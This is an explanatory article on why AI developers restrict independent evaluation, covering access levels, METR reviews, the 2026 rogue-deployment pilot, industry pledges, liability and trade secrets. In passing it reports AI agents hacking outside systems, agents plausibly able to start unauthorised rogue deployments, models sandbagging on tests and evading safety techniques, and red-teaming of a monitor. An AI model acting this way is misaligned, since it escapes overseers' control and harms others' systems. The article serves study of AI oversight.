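# Why AI Companies Resist Independent Evaluation: Fear of Consequences, Trade Secrets or Misuse Risk

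## What independent evaluation is, and how much of it AI companies allow

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of an AI model, or of a company's safety practices, by people who don't work for the company or answer to it for their conclusions. Evaluators ask, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks, and whether it deceives the people who run it and the company would notice such deception. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, matter most here. A handful of companies build them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others in China.

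Outsiders have mostly needed a company's permission to examine its AI models before release. The company chooses the testers, decides how much access they get, and often has a say in what they publish. Critics suspect that companies restrict access because they fear lawsuits and bad press. Companies cite trade secrets and the risk that people could use a model, or information about it, to cause serious harm. Since September 2026, the leading American developers have said they welcome outside evaluators, and most of the argument is now about the terms of evaluation.

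### First, second and third parties

Auditors in older industries classify evaluations by who conducts them. In a first-party evaluation, a company tests its own product. In a second-party evaluation, the tester is someone with a stake in the business, such as a customer checking a supplier or a contractor who follows the company's instructions and gives it the results. Only a third-party evaluation, done by someone outside these relationships, is properly called "independent".

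AI companies use "third party" more loosely than auditors do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to three kinds of work. In the first, outside laboratories test a model using their own methods. In the second, outside reviewers check OpenAI's methods, as they did for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, and it asked outsiders to criticize that experiment because few of them had the resources to repeat it. In the third, specialists in a field try the model on problems of their own and fill in surveys, which OpenAI uses in its own assessment. An auditor would probably call this last kind second-party work, since OpenAI draws the conclusion.

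Payment also makes it harder to tell which evaluations are independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but says that no payment depends on the result and that some assessors decline the money.

All of these people are invited evaluators, whom the company has chosen and given access under contract. An uninvited researcher tests a released product through an ordinary account, without the company's agreement. Nobody can veto such a study in advance, but the researcher sees only what customers see and risks losing the account or being sued. Because of these risks, some researchers want a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith testing.

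Three evaluators come up often. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for serious risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The rest of the field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names only a few other private specialists, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It reports that few developers take part in evaluations, all of them voluntarily, and that most of the work measures what models can do, while little of it examines how companies run themselves.

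People disagree about what evaluators should do. Much of the discussion in 2026 has been about "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that this is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software repository Hugging Face. In Cotra's view, outsiders should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and producing their own evidence. This requires more access than checking claims does, and it gives companies more to worry about, because nobody knows beforehand what the investigators will find.

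### Kinds of access

The least a company can offer is black-box access, which lets the evaluator give the model tasks and see its answers, but not its internal workings or training. METR (2026) had only slightly more than this when it tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, before deployment. Its staff ran the model on 38 of their hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on its abilities, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied on general trends and a small amount of extra information that Anthropic chose to share.

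The public product also refuses many dangerous requests, so black-box testing may show how well the refusals work but very little about what the model could do without them. Testers can avoid this problem by using a safeguards-off model, a version without the refusals and filters. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave organizations working on cybersecurity and biology versions with and without these safeguards. It also had a panel of experts try biological scenarios on a version that answers any request and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Several other organizations could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This text may contain the only evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose during a test.

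Evaluators can also read a company's internal documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only such a document can tell whether the company's argument follows from its evidence, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company left evidence out.

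Anthropic gave METR more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, supplying a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews cover different subjects, so comparing them reveals little about the value of access. But METR probably could not have got far with the threshold question from a document alone.

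Outside evaluators get the most access when they are embedded, which means they work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this lets them watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. Nuclear regulators have long relied on people on site, but the practice is new in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most earlier third-party evaluations gave evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. Without that access, an evaluator can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether the company's monitoring works or whether staff follow the safety policy.

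### Four points at which a company can resist

A company can refuse testers any access, give them only shallow access, give them deep access but control what they publish, or give them deep access and let them publish freely but ignore what they find.

METR's earliest work shows how little it may be worth for a company to let outsiders test a model if it concedes nothing else. In 2023, when METR was still a team within the Alignment Research Center, OpenAI and Anthropic let it test GPT-4 and Claude before release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, and rejects the word "audit", which outsiders had come to use. METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally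 agreed that those findings would affect the decision to release.

A company may also allow more evaluation than it has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework a score of 25% on having third parties replicate evaluations. The framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties only if its leadership decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In practice OpenAI has been more open than this, though it could stop without breaking its promise. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine published METR evaluations of OpenAI models, from March 2023 to June 2026, that had the company's cooperation.

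Companies do sometimes act on what outside evaluators tell them. In the gpt-oss review, the outside reviewers' recommendations changed the final experiment, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. But the reviewers were helping to improve a method at OpenAI's request, so the stakes were modest compared with a recommendation to delay a profitable product.

### Fear, rationality and whom a restriction protects

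A company can have both fear and rational reasons for restricting outsiders. If its lawyers expect a published finding to be used as evidence in court, the company has something real to fear, and keeping the finding private may be a rational response. A company that restricts outsiders without being afraid can still be acting purely for its own benefit.

A restriction on what evaluators publish may protect the public or the company, and it helps to ask which. Suppose an evaluator discovers a series of prompts that gets a model to give working instructions for growing a pathogen. The public is safer if the report leaves out the prompts, but hiding the fact that such prompts exist protects the company and leaves customers and regulators worse off. The company could describe both omissions as a matter of security.

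Secrecy about how a company trained its model can serve both the company and the public. Training details are valuable to competitors, and people who worry about a race between developers would add that helping every competitor catch up makes the world less safe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This is not suspicious in itself, since a company can gain from a restriction and still be truthful about its reason for it. But the stated reason cannot settle why a company restricts information, so the main evidence has to be the pattern of what companies permit and refuse.

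### How much outside testing reaches the public

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced 519 evaluations to the organizations that carried them out and to those organizations' funders. These were all the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that companies issue with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests. The developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally, and others had done the remaining 166 or so.

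Those 166 are less varied than you might expect from the number. The few visible outside evaluators work for one developer after another, and in some cases the developers help fund them. The rest of the money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that recur more often than chance would explain.

How worrying this concentration is depends on what one thinks a healthy field would look like at this age. Few people can do the work, and funders who care about the subject will tend to find the same groups. Concentration makes outside evaluation fragile, since a change of mind by one or two funders, or a falling-out between one evaluator and one company, could remove a noticeable part of it, but it doesn't prove bias. The 68% should also be read cautiously, because the paper's network reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose, and a system card need not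 mention every test. Such a count also gives an afternoon's run of a standard benchmark the same weight as an investigation lasting weeks.

METR depends on AI companies for access but not for money. It takes no payment from them for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, so no developer can cut off its funding. But it accepts free model access and usage from the companies, and it could not do its most in-depth work without their permission.

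### The pilot of February and March 2026

The first large test of deeper access across several companies ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the test, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

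Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote one public report on the industry. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down.

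This was an advance on 2023 because METR examined companies as well as products, saw models that the public could not use, and did not need participants to approve the final text. Participants could still remove non-public information about themselves. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without METR disclosing that it had. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any companies besides the four that finished had started and withdrawn.

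METR acknowledges that it offered such terms because its work relies on good relations with the companies. This affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. In some cases, its staff left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Any careful author might do the same, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back has an added reason to leave out claims that make the company look bad.

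### The pledges of autumn 2026

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately, whatever the others did (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). The evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control. This access was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, to be followed by common safety standards among companies in democracies and then agreements with authoritarian states.

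Shortly before the pledge, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in public, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and several of Coxon's colleagues had backed the message. The industry was also dealing with a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The pledge's timing is consistent with a sincere response to growing danger, an attempt to repair a reputation, or some of each.

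On September 18 Anthropic announced the first named partner, the consulting firm Accenture, which would embed evaluators through its specialist AI business, Faculty. The evaluators would test and attack models, assess whether the models behave as intended, and probe the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

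Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that, in the same announcement, Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better and that it is paying because neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic listed independence among its criteria for evaluators, saying they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably meets this standard because it is a very large firm with many other clients. But it is Anthropic's paid contractor and a major customer as well as its evaluator, and an auditor in an older industry would have trouble calling it a third party.

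METR fits the description better. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, and used it heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, no other developer is publicly known to have gone as far in letting outside evaluators in or in how much access it gives them.

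On September 29, OpenAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord has no legal force so far, but the administration is considering whether to give it some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

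The accord at first had no deadlines. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that in early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same day, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance. Auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that lets an auditor in, and leave for later how deep the audit goes, what is published and how the company responds to the findings.

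### Who allows what

The table compares the main developers as of early December 2026. It draws on METR's published evaluations and projects and on the accord's list of signatories, so it covers only public information. For outside testing, it includes only METR's work and the Accenture contract.

| Developer | METR's published model evaluations | METR's early 2026 pilot | Outsiders with access to internal systems | White House accord |
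|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | With the company's cooperation | Took part | One METR employee for three weeks (published March 2026); six METR staff since October; Accenture announced | Signed |
| OpenAI | With the company's cooperation | Took part | One METR and one Redwood Research employee for three weeks (published October 2026) | Signed |
| Google | None listed | Took part | None known beyond the pilot | Signed |
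| Meta | None listed | Took part | None known beyond the pilot | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | None listed | Not named | None known | Signed, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Without the company's involvement | Not named | None known | Not a signatory |

OpenAI's practice is closer to Anthropic's than their pledges might suggest. The two visitors listed for OpenAI, one of them from the safety research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system it uses to catch misbehaving AI agents, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI probably would not have invited this if it cared only about appearances. But an evaluator on a three-week visit sees a company only at a time the company has picked.

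Google's and Meta's willingness to allow independent evaluation is harder to judge. All twelve evaluations that METR lists as partnerships concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But in the pilot, Google and Meta gave METR the same basic access as the other two companies, including internal models and raw chains of thought, which is more than most evaluators get. Both can evidently provide this access when they choose to. It is not publicly known whether either has agreed to anything permanent, and their choice of auditors under the accord will be the first indication.

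Less evidence is available about SpaceXAI. It has given METR model access and free usage, but METR lists no published evaluation of its models, and the company is not one of the pilot's four participants. Companies could leave the pilot without public disclosure, so SpaceXAI may have refused to join or dropped out, or METR may never have asked it.

METR tested Chinese models three times in 2025 without the developers' involvement. Two of the tests covered only DeepSeek's models, and the third covered DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models. METR could do this because both companies let anyone download their models' weights. With the weights, researchers can look inside a model, retrain it and remove its safeguards without the company's permission, whereas American companies grant such access only under contract. Researchers still can't see the training records, the unreleased models or the company's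 own use of AI. It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek or Alibaba would show any of these to a foreign evaluator, or already shows them to a Chinese one.

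## The case that companies fear legal and reputational consequences

Researchers who test AI products without an invitation tend to hold this view most firmly. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says that few companies let such researchers test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". The longer paper behind the brief, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), compares AI companies with social media platforms, which used their terms of service to restrict researchers and journalists. It says that limiting access can spare a company "dangerous headlines, public relations fallout, and lawsuits", to the public's detriment. AI companies also have more control than the platforms had, because anyone can read a public post, while only the account holder sees a chatbot's answers.

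The argument applies even when executives sincerely believe that their product is safe, because they can still see little to gain from a test. A clean result would only confirm what they already tell customers, but a bad one would create a document that a plaintiff's lawyer, a regulator or a journalist could use. Declining the test avoids creating that document.

### How a test result becomes evidence

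Suppose an outside evaluator tells a company that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations, and such advice later harms a customer. A customer suing for negligence in an American court has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and done more about it. Without the evaluator's report, this usually means hiring experts to argue over what the industry knew at the time. The customer can instead use the report to show when the company learned of the problem, and ask what it did next.

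The customer's lawyers get the report through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery also covers drafts, emails and test logs, and the lawyers can subpoena the evaluator too. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says that good red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws) leaves "a considerable paper trail". Companies therefore have a reason not to create that trail. They are most exposed legally when they ran a test, found a flaw and can't show that they dealt with it.

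The report can help prove negligence in court, because a company that knows of a danger has to do more about it than one that could not have known. It can also help prove failure to warn, since manufacturers must tell users about dangers they know of or should know of. It probably matters most for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Most states require something worse than carelessness for these, such as conscious disregard for others' safety, and that is very hard to prove without evidence of what the company knew.

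A company can reduce its legal risk by running tests through its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, so a plaintiff usually can't obtain them. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company generally loses it by sharing the communication with outsiders who aren't helping its lawyers. An evaluator who works for the company's lawyers and reports only to them is not independent, and plaintiffs can read whatever an evaluator publishes. The features that make an evaluation independent therefore also make it hard to keep out of court, unless the law grants audits their own privilege.

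However, the report helps only a plaintiff whose injury matches the flaw it describes. In December 2025, California's court administrators assigned a judge to consider whether to coordinate several product liability suits against OpenAI. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the growing number of claims behind the request for coordination, which allege that chatbots caused psychological harm, failed to disengage from people in crisis, or lacked adequate safeguards. A METR report on whether AI agents could escape a company's control would do little for these plaintiffs. Liability therefore gives companies a much clearer reason to resist tests of how chatbots treat vulnerable people than to resist most of METR's work. That may be changing, since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, and a company suing over damage and repair costs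 would find METR's work very useful.

Some kinds of testing carry legal risk before they produce any result. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes an opinion article by Riana Pfefferkorn on tests of whether a model will produce illegal sexual content. Pfefferkorn argues that current law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers from prosecution, and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. This is a clear example of companies fearing legal consequences, but it doesn't suggest that they have anything to hide.

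### Lawsuits that use test results

Plaintiffs already use tests against AI companies. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles nearly word for word. The newspaper's side had obtained them by testing the model uninvited. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. A company that has faced such a lawsuit has some reason to treat any outside tester as a possible litigant.

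A company's own records can be just as damaging. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI knew he was at risk because its monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that nothing ended the conversations. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the model, GPT-4o, too little, squeezing months of planned safety testing into one week.

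Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. According to investingLive's *Key takeaways for equity investors* (2026), the suit alleges that the company knowingly released and marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious safety risks. To prove knowledge and concealment, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI knew about its product, and test results are an obvious source. The same guide lists "discovery risk" among the things investors should watch. It also explains why AI companies may have more to fear than earlier internet companies. Terrorism-related suits against Google, Twitter and Facebook mostly failed because courts saw the platforms as intermediaries for other people's content, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers.

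### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how this can lead a sensible company to avoid a test that everyone else would want. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product has a serious flaw. If it isn't fixed, the flaw would cause $100 million of harm, and the company would pay $50 million of that in court damages. The rest would fall on people who never sue or can't prove their case. Fixing the flaw costs $80 million. A court triples the damages if the company knew about the flaw. The test is free and never misses the flaw.

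If the company doesn't test, it has a 0.2 chance of paying $50 million, or $10 million on average. If it tests, it has the same 0.2 chance of finding the flaw and having to choose between an $80 million repair and $150 million in tripled damages. It chooses the repair, so testing costs it 0.2 × $80 million, or $16 million on average. Not testing therefore saves the company an average of $6 million. The public would prefer the test, because an average of $16 million in repairs is better than $20 million in harm.

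The table shows how the result depends on the rule for damages. The cost to society includes harm and repairs but not damages, which only move money from one party to another.

| When courts triple damages | Company's cost, no test | Company's cost, test | Society's cost, no test | Society's cost, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $10m | $10m | $20m | $20m |
| If the company knew | $10m | $16m | $20m | $16m |
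| If the company knew or failed to test | $30m | $16m | $20m | $16m |

If damages were not tripled, the test would be useless, because a company that found the flaw would pay $50 million in damages rather than spend $80 million on a repair, and the harm would still happen. The penalty for knowing about the flaw makes the company fix it, but also makes the company avoid the test. Abolishing the penalty would remove the company's fear of testing along with most of the test's benefit.

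A second penalty, for failing to test, reverses the incentive. Not testing then costs 0.2 × $150 million, or $30 million, against $16 million for testing. Courts wouldn't have to impose this penalty every time, because in this example testing is cheaper for the company whenever the chance of the penalty is above 30%.

The 20% doesn't affect whether the company wants the test, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. Under the second rule, the company wants the test only when a repair costs less than the damages it would otherwise pay, here $50 million, while society wants it whenever a repair costs less than the harm, here $100 million. They disagree about flaws that cost between $50 million and $100 million to fix, but agree about cheaper ones. This fits Stanford HAI's observation that some companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws, while few strongly encourage safety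 research. Engineers can often patch a security hole in a few days, but changing how a model talks to a delusional user may mean retraining it, which might not work.

The same figures apply to a company's own tests, so they better explain reluctance to test at all than reluctance to admit outsiders. Outside evaluators add publicity. If the product is already on sale, people it has harmed can also learn from a published report that they may have a case, and more than $50 million of the harm may reach court.

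### What a listed company owes its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, which gave it a new group of possible plaintiffs. Before selling shares to the public, an American company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in that statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over a company's later statements generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and evidence that executives had read a report contradicting those statements helps them do so.

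The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 securities class actions between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026 that accused companies of false or misleading statements about AI. These suits included Section 11 claims more often than other securities class actions did. The count is weaker evidence about safety testing than it may appear, because many of the suits concern "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI, and some defendants are not technology companies.

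Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* describes a ruling that let investors sue over a company's claims that its AI beat traditional credit scoring. The court allowed the suit because the claims were specific, material and verifiable. A vague promise to take safety seriously would be much harder to sue over. Independent tests can verify specific claims, so a company that makes many of them about safety gives evaluators more to contradict. Other investors have sued companies for saying too little about AI's risks.

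Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risk warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing. In them, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned may decline. It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down in the same document by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both descriptions can be right, because a company has good legal reasons to list every risk and good commercial reasons not to dwell on the worst.

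Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators by itself, but will take the further steps in Amodei's plan to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. Investors can hold a company to what it tells them, so if Anthropic quietly shut its evaluators out, its earlier statements could look misleading. Securities law therefore gives the company reason to worry about what evaluators find, but also reason to keep them.

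As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has somewhat more freedom than most companies to accept costs for safety. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could defend an expensive test on those grounds. They could probably defend refusing one too, since the company must balance these interests but not in any particular way.

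### Findings that cost money without a lawsuit

An evaluator's finding can have serious consequences for a company even if nobody sues. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic links its decisions about developing and releasing models to the risks it identifies. If an outsider concludes that a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds, Anthropic may have to add safeguards, wait, or publicly explain why it is doing neither.

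In November 2026, the policy affected what Anthropic told investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in an amended filing on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Three days later, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The order of events doesn't prove that METR prompted the change. But courts have sometimes found it misleading to tell investors that something may happen when it already has, so a company's lawyers would have reason to care whether an evaluator thinks the company has crossed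 a threshold.

Delay would also be very costly. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the company would owe much of that whether or not it had a new model on sale. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, the activity that the threshold covers.

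The cost of bad press is harder to estimate. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists how a model failure could hurt investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security spending, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers. Damaged trust is probably the most serious of these for Anthropic, because safety is central to its brand. An embarrassing report does more harm to a company that has marketed itself as careful than to one that hasn't.

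A developer that lets in outside evaluators gets headlines about its flaws, while a rival with the same flaws and no evaluators gets none. Customers who read only the headlines will conclude that the more open company is the more dangerous one. Fear of this could keep a company closed even if its managers were sure its models were safer than everyone else's.

### Reasons to doubt the fear explanation

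Ignorance is a weaker defense than the worked example's second rule implies. Liability for negligence can depend on what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and the Raine complaint treats rushed testing as a wrong in its own right. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, from the international law firm CMS, warns that a company can run into legal trouble by red teaming, by not red teaming, or by doing it inadequately. A thorough outside test, followed by a repair, is some of the best evidence of reasonable care that a defendant can present.

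How much this helps depends on what other companies do, because courts consider an industry's normal practice when they decide what was reasonable. In 2023, hardly any company allowed outside evaluation, so refusing it was normal. If the six signatories of the White House accord hire auditors as promised, a plaintiff will be able to ask why any other developer did not, and the law will move closer to the third row of the table. Fear should therefore explain less of the resistance today than it did a few years ago.

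Companies also publish unflattering information about themselves. In its risk report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it gave itself a worse safety rating than in February. A company acting mainly out of fear of bad press would have left this out. The disclosure did bring bad press, in The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

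But a company that discloses its own failings chooses the wording and the date, and avoids the worse publicity of someone else revealing them first. Legal caution can also encourage disclosure, since investors will struggle to show that a company hid a risk it had described to them at length. Anthropic's disclosures are good evidence that it can tolerate embarrassment, but weaker evidence of how it would treat an outsider who might find something it hadn't already decided to reveal.

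A clean report can also be worth money. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible outside scrutiny would make customers and investors more confident about AI in high-stakes work, and that insurers need a way to check whether promised safeguards exist. In the worked example, testing costs the company $6 million more than not testing, but there is an 80% chance that the product is sound. If a clean report brought in more than $7.5 million of extra business, the company would choose to test without any pressure from courts. If a bad report would also lose it $50 million in sales, a clean one would have to bring in more than $20 million. For a developer with Anthropic's revenue, $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, either figure looks small compared with what a hospital chain or a bank might spend after a convincing audit. But customers have to be able to tell a convincing audit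 from a weak one, and without agreed standards most of them can't.

### Whether anyone has seen a company refuse out of fear

A memo showing that executives rejected a safety test for fear of legal liability would be much better evidence than any of these incentives. Stanford HAI's charge that companies fear exposing flaws is based on a review of seven developers' policies, access rules and enforcement. The review found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and that their terms of service often prohibited it. These policies show that companies restrict testing but not why, because a company worried about criminal misuse would write many of the same terms.

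A case from social media comes closer. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta stopped an internal study after early results suggested that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The case differs from refusing an outside evaluation of an AI model, because Meta ran the research itself, on its own users, and is accused of burying bad results. But the filings show that documents about a company's motives can become public when a lawsuit gets far enough into discovery, and that people can still dispute what those documents mean.

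Any similar document about AI testing would be unlikely to become public. A company's lawyers are the people most likely to advise against a test on grounds of liability, and attorney-client privilege would normally keep their advice from plaintiffs and the public. We should expect few such memos to be available whether or not fear is common, so their scarcity shouldn't count for much on either side.

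## The case that companies are protecting trade secrets

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that the companies worried about exposing trade secrets. A company with this worry may have nothing embarrassing to hide, since the information it most wants to keep from rivals may be about what it does best. The loss from revealing information, even favorable information, is called a disclosure cost, and it can be very large for a frontier developer.

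### What an evaluator learns that a rival would want

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic illustrates what an evaluator can see. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, staffing data, performance data on released and unreleased models, and figures for training compute (the computing power used to make a model). But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

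A rival could use most of this information. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one learns that the other trained its model with a quarter as much computing power. It then knows that a fourfold saving is possible and can assign researchers to look for it, even without knowing how the other company did it. Staffing data would help it decide where to look, because a company with forty people working on an unpublished technique probably considers it promising.

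Training methods are even more valuable, since a rival could apply them directly. Records of failed experiments are also valuable, because a competitor can avoid repeating them. Information about an unreleased model goes out of date sooner, but a rival that knew a much better programming model was coming in six weeks could cut its prices or move up its own launch.

### How the law protects a secret

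A company that patents an invention has to publish how it works, and the patent eventually expires. Trade-secret law requires no publication and sets no time limit, but a company can lose the protection much more easily. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Most states have a similar test.

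Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. Courts look at whether the company limited access to people who needed it, marked documents as confidential and had recipients sign non-disclosure agreements. A company that shows its training methods to an evaluator under such an agreement generally keeps its protection. If it shows them to someone with no duty of confidence, it can lose its rights in the secret. Careless sharing can also weaken the company's case years later against an employee who took unrelated files to a competitor, because the employee can argue that the company never treated them as secret.

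The law therefore gives companies good reason to insist on contracts and access limits, but little reason to turn away an evaluator who accepts them. The greater danger is that an evaluator breaks its contract and publishes a secret. The company could sue, but its competitors would still know the secret, and a nonprofit like METR could not pay for the loss of one worth billions.

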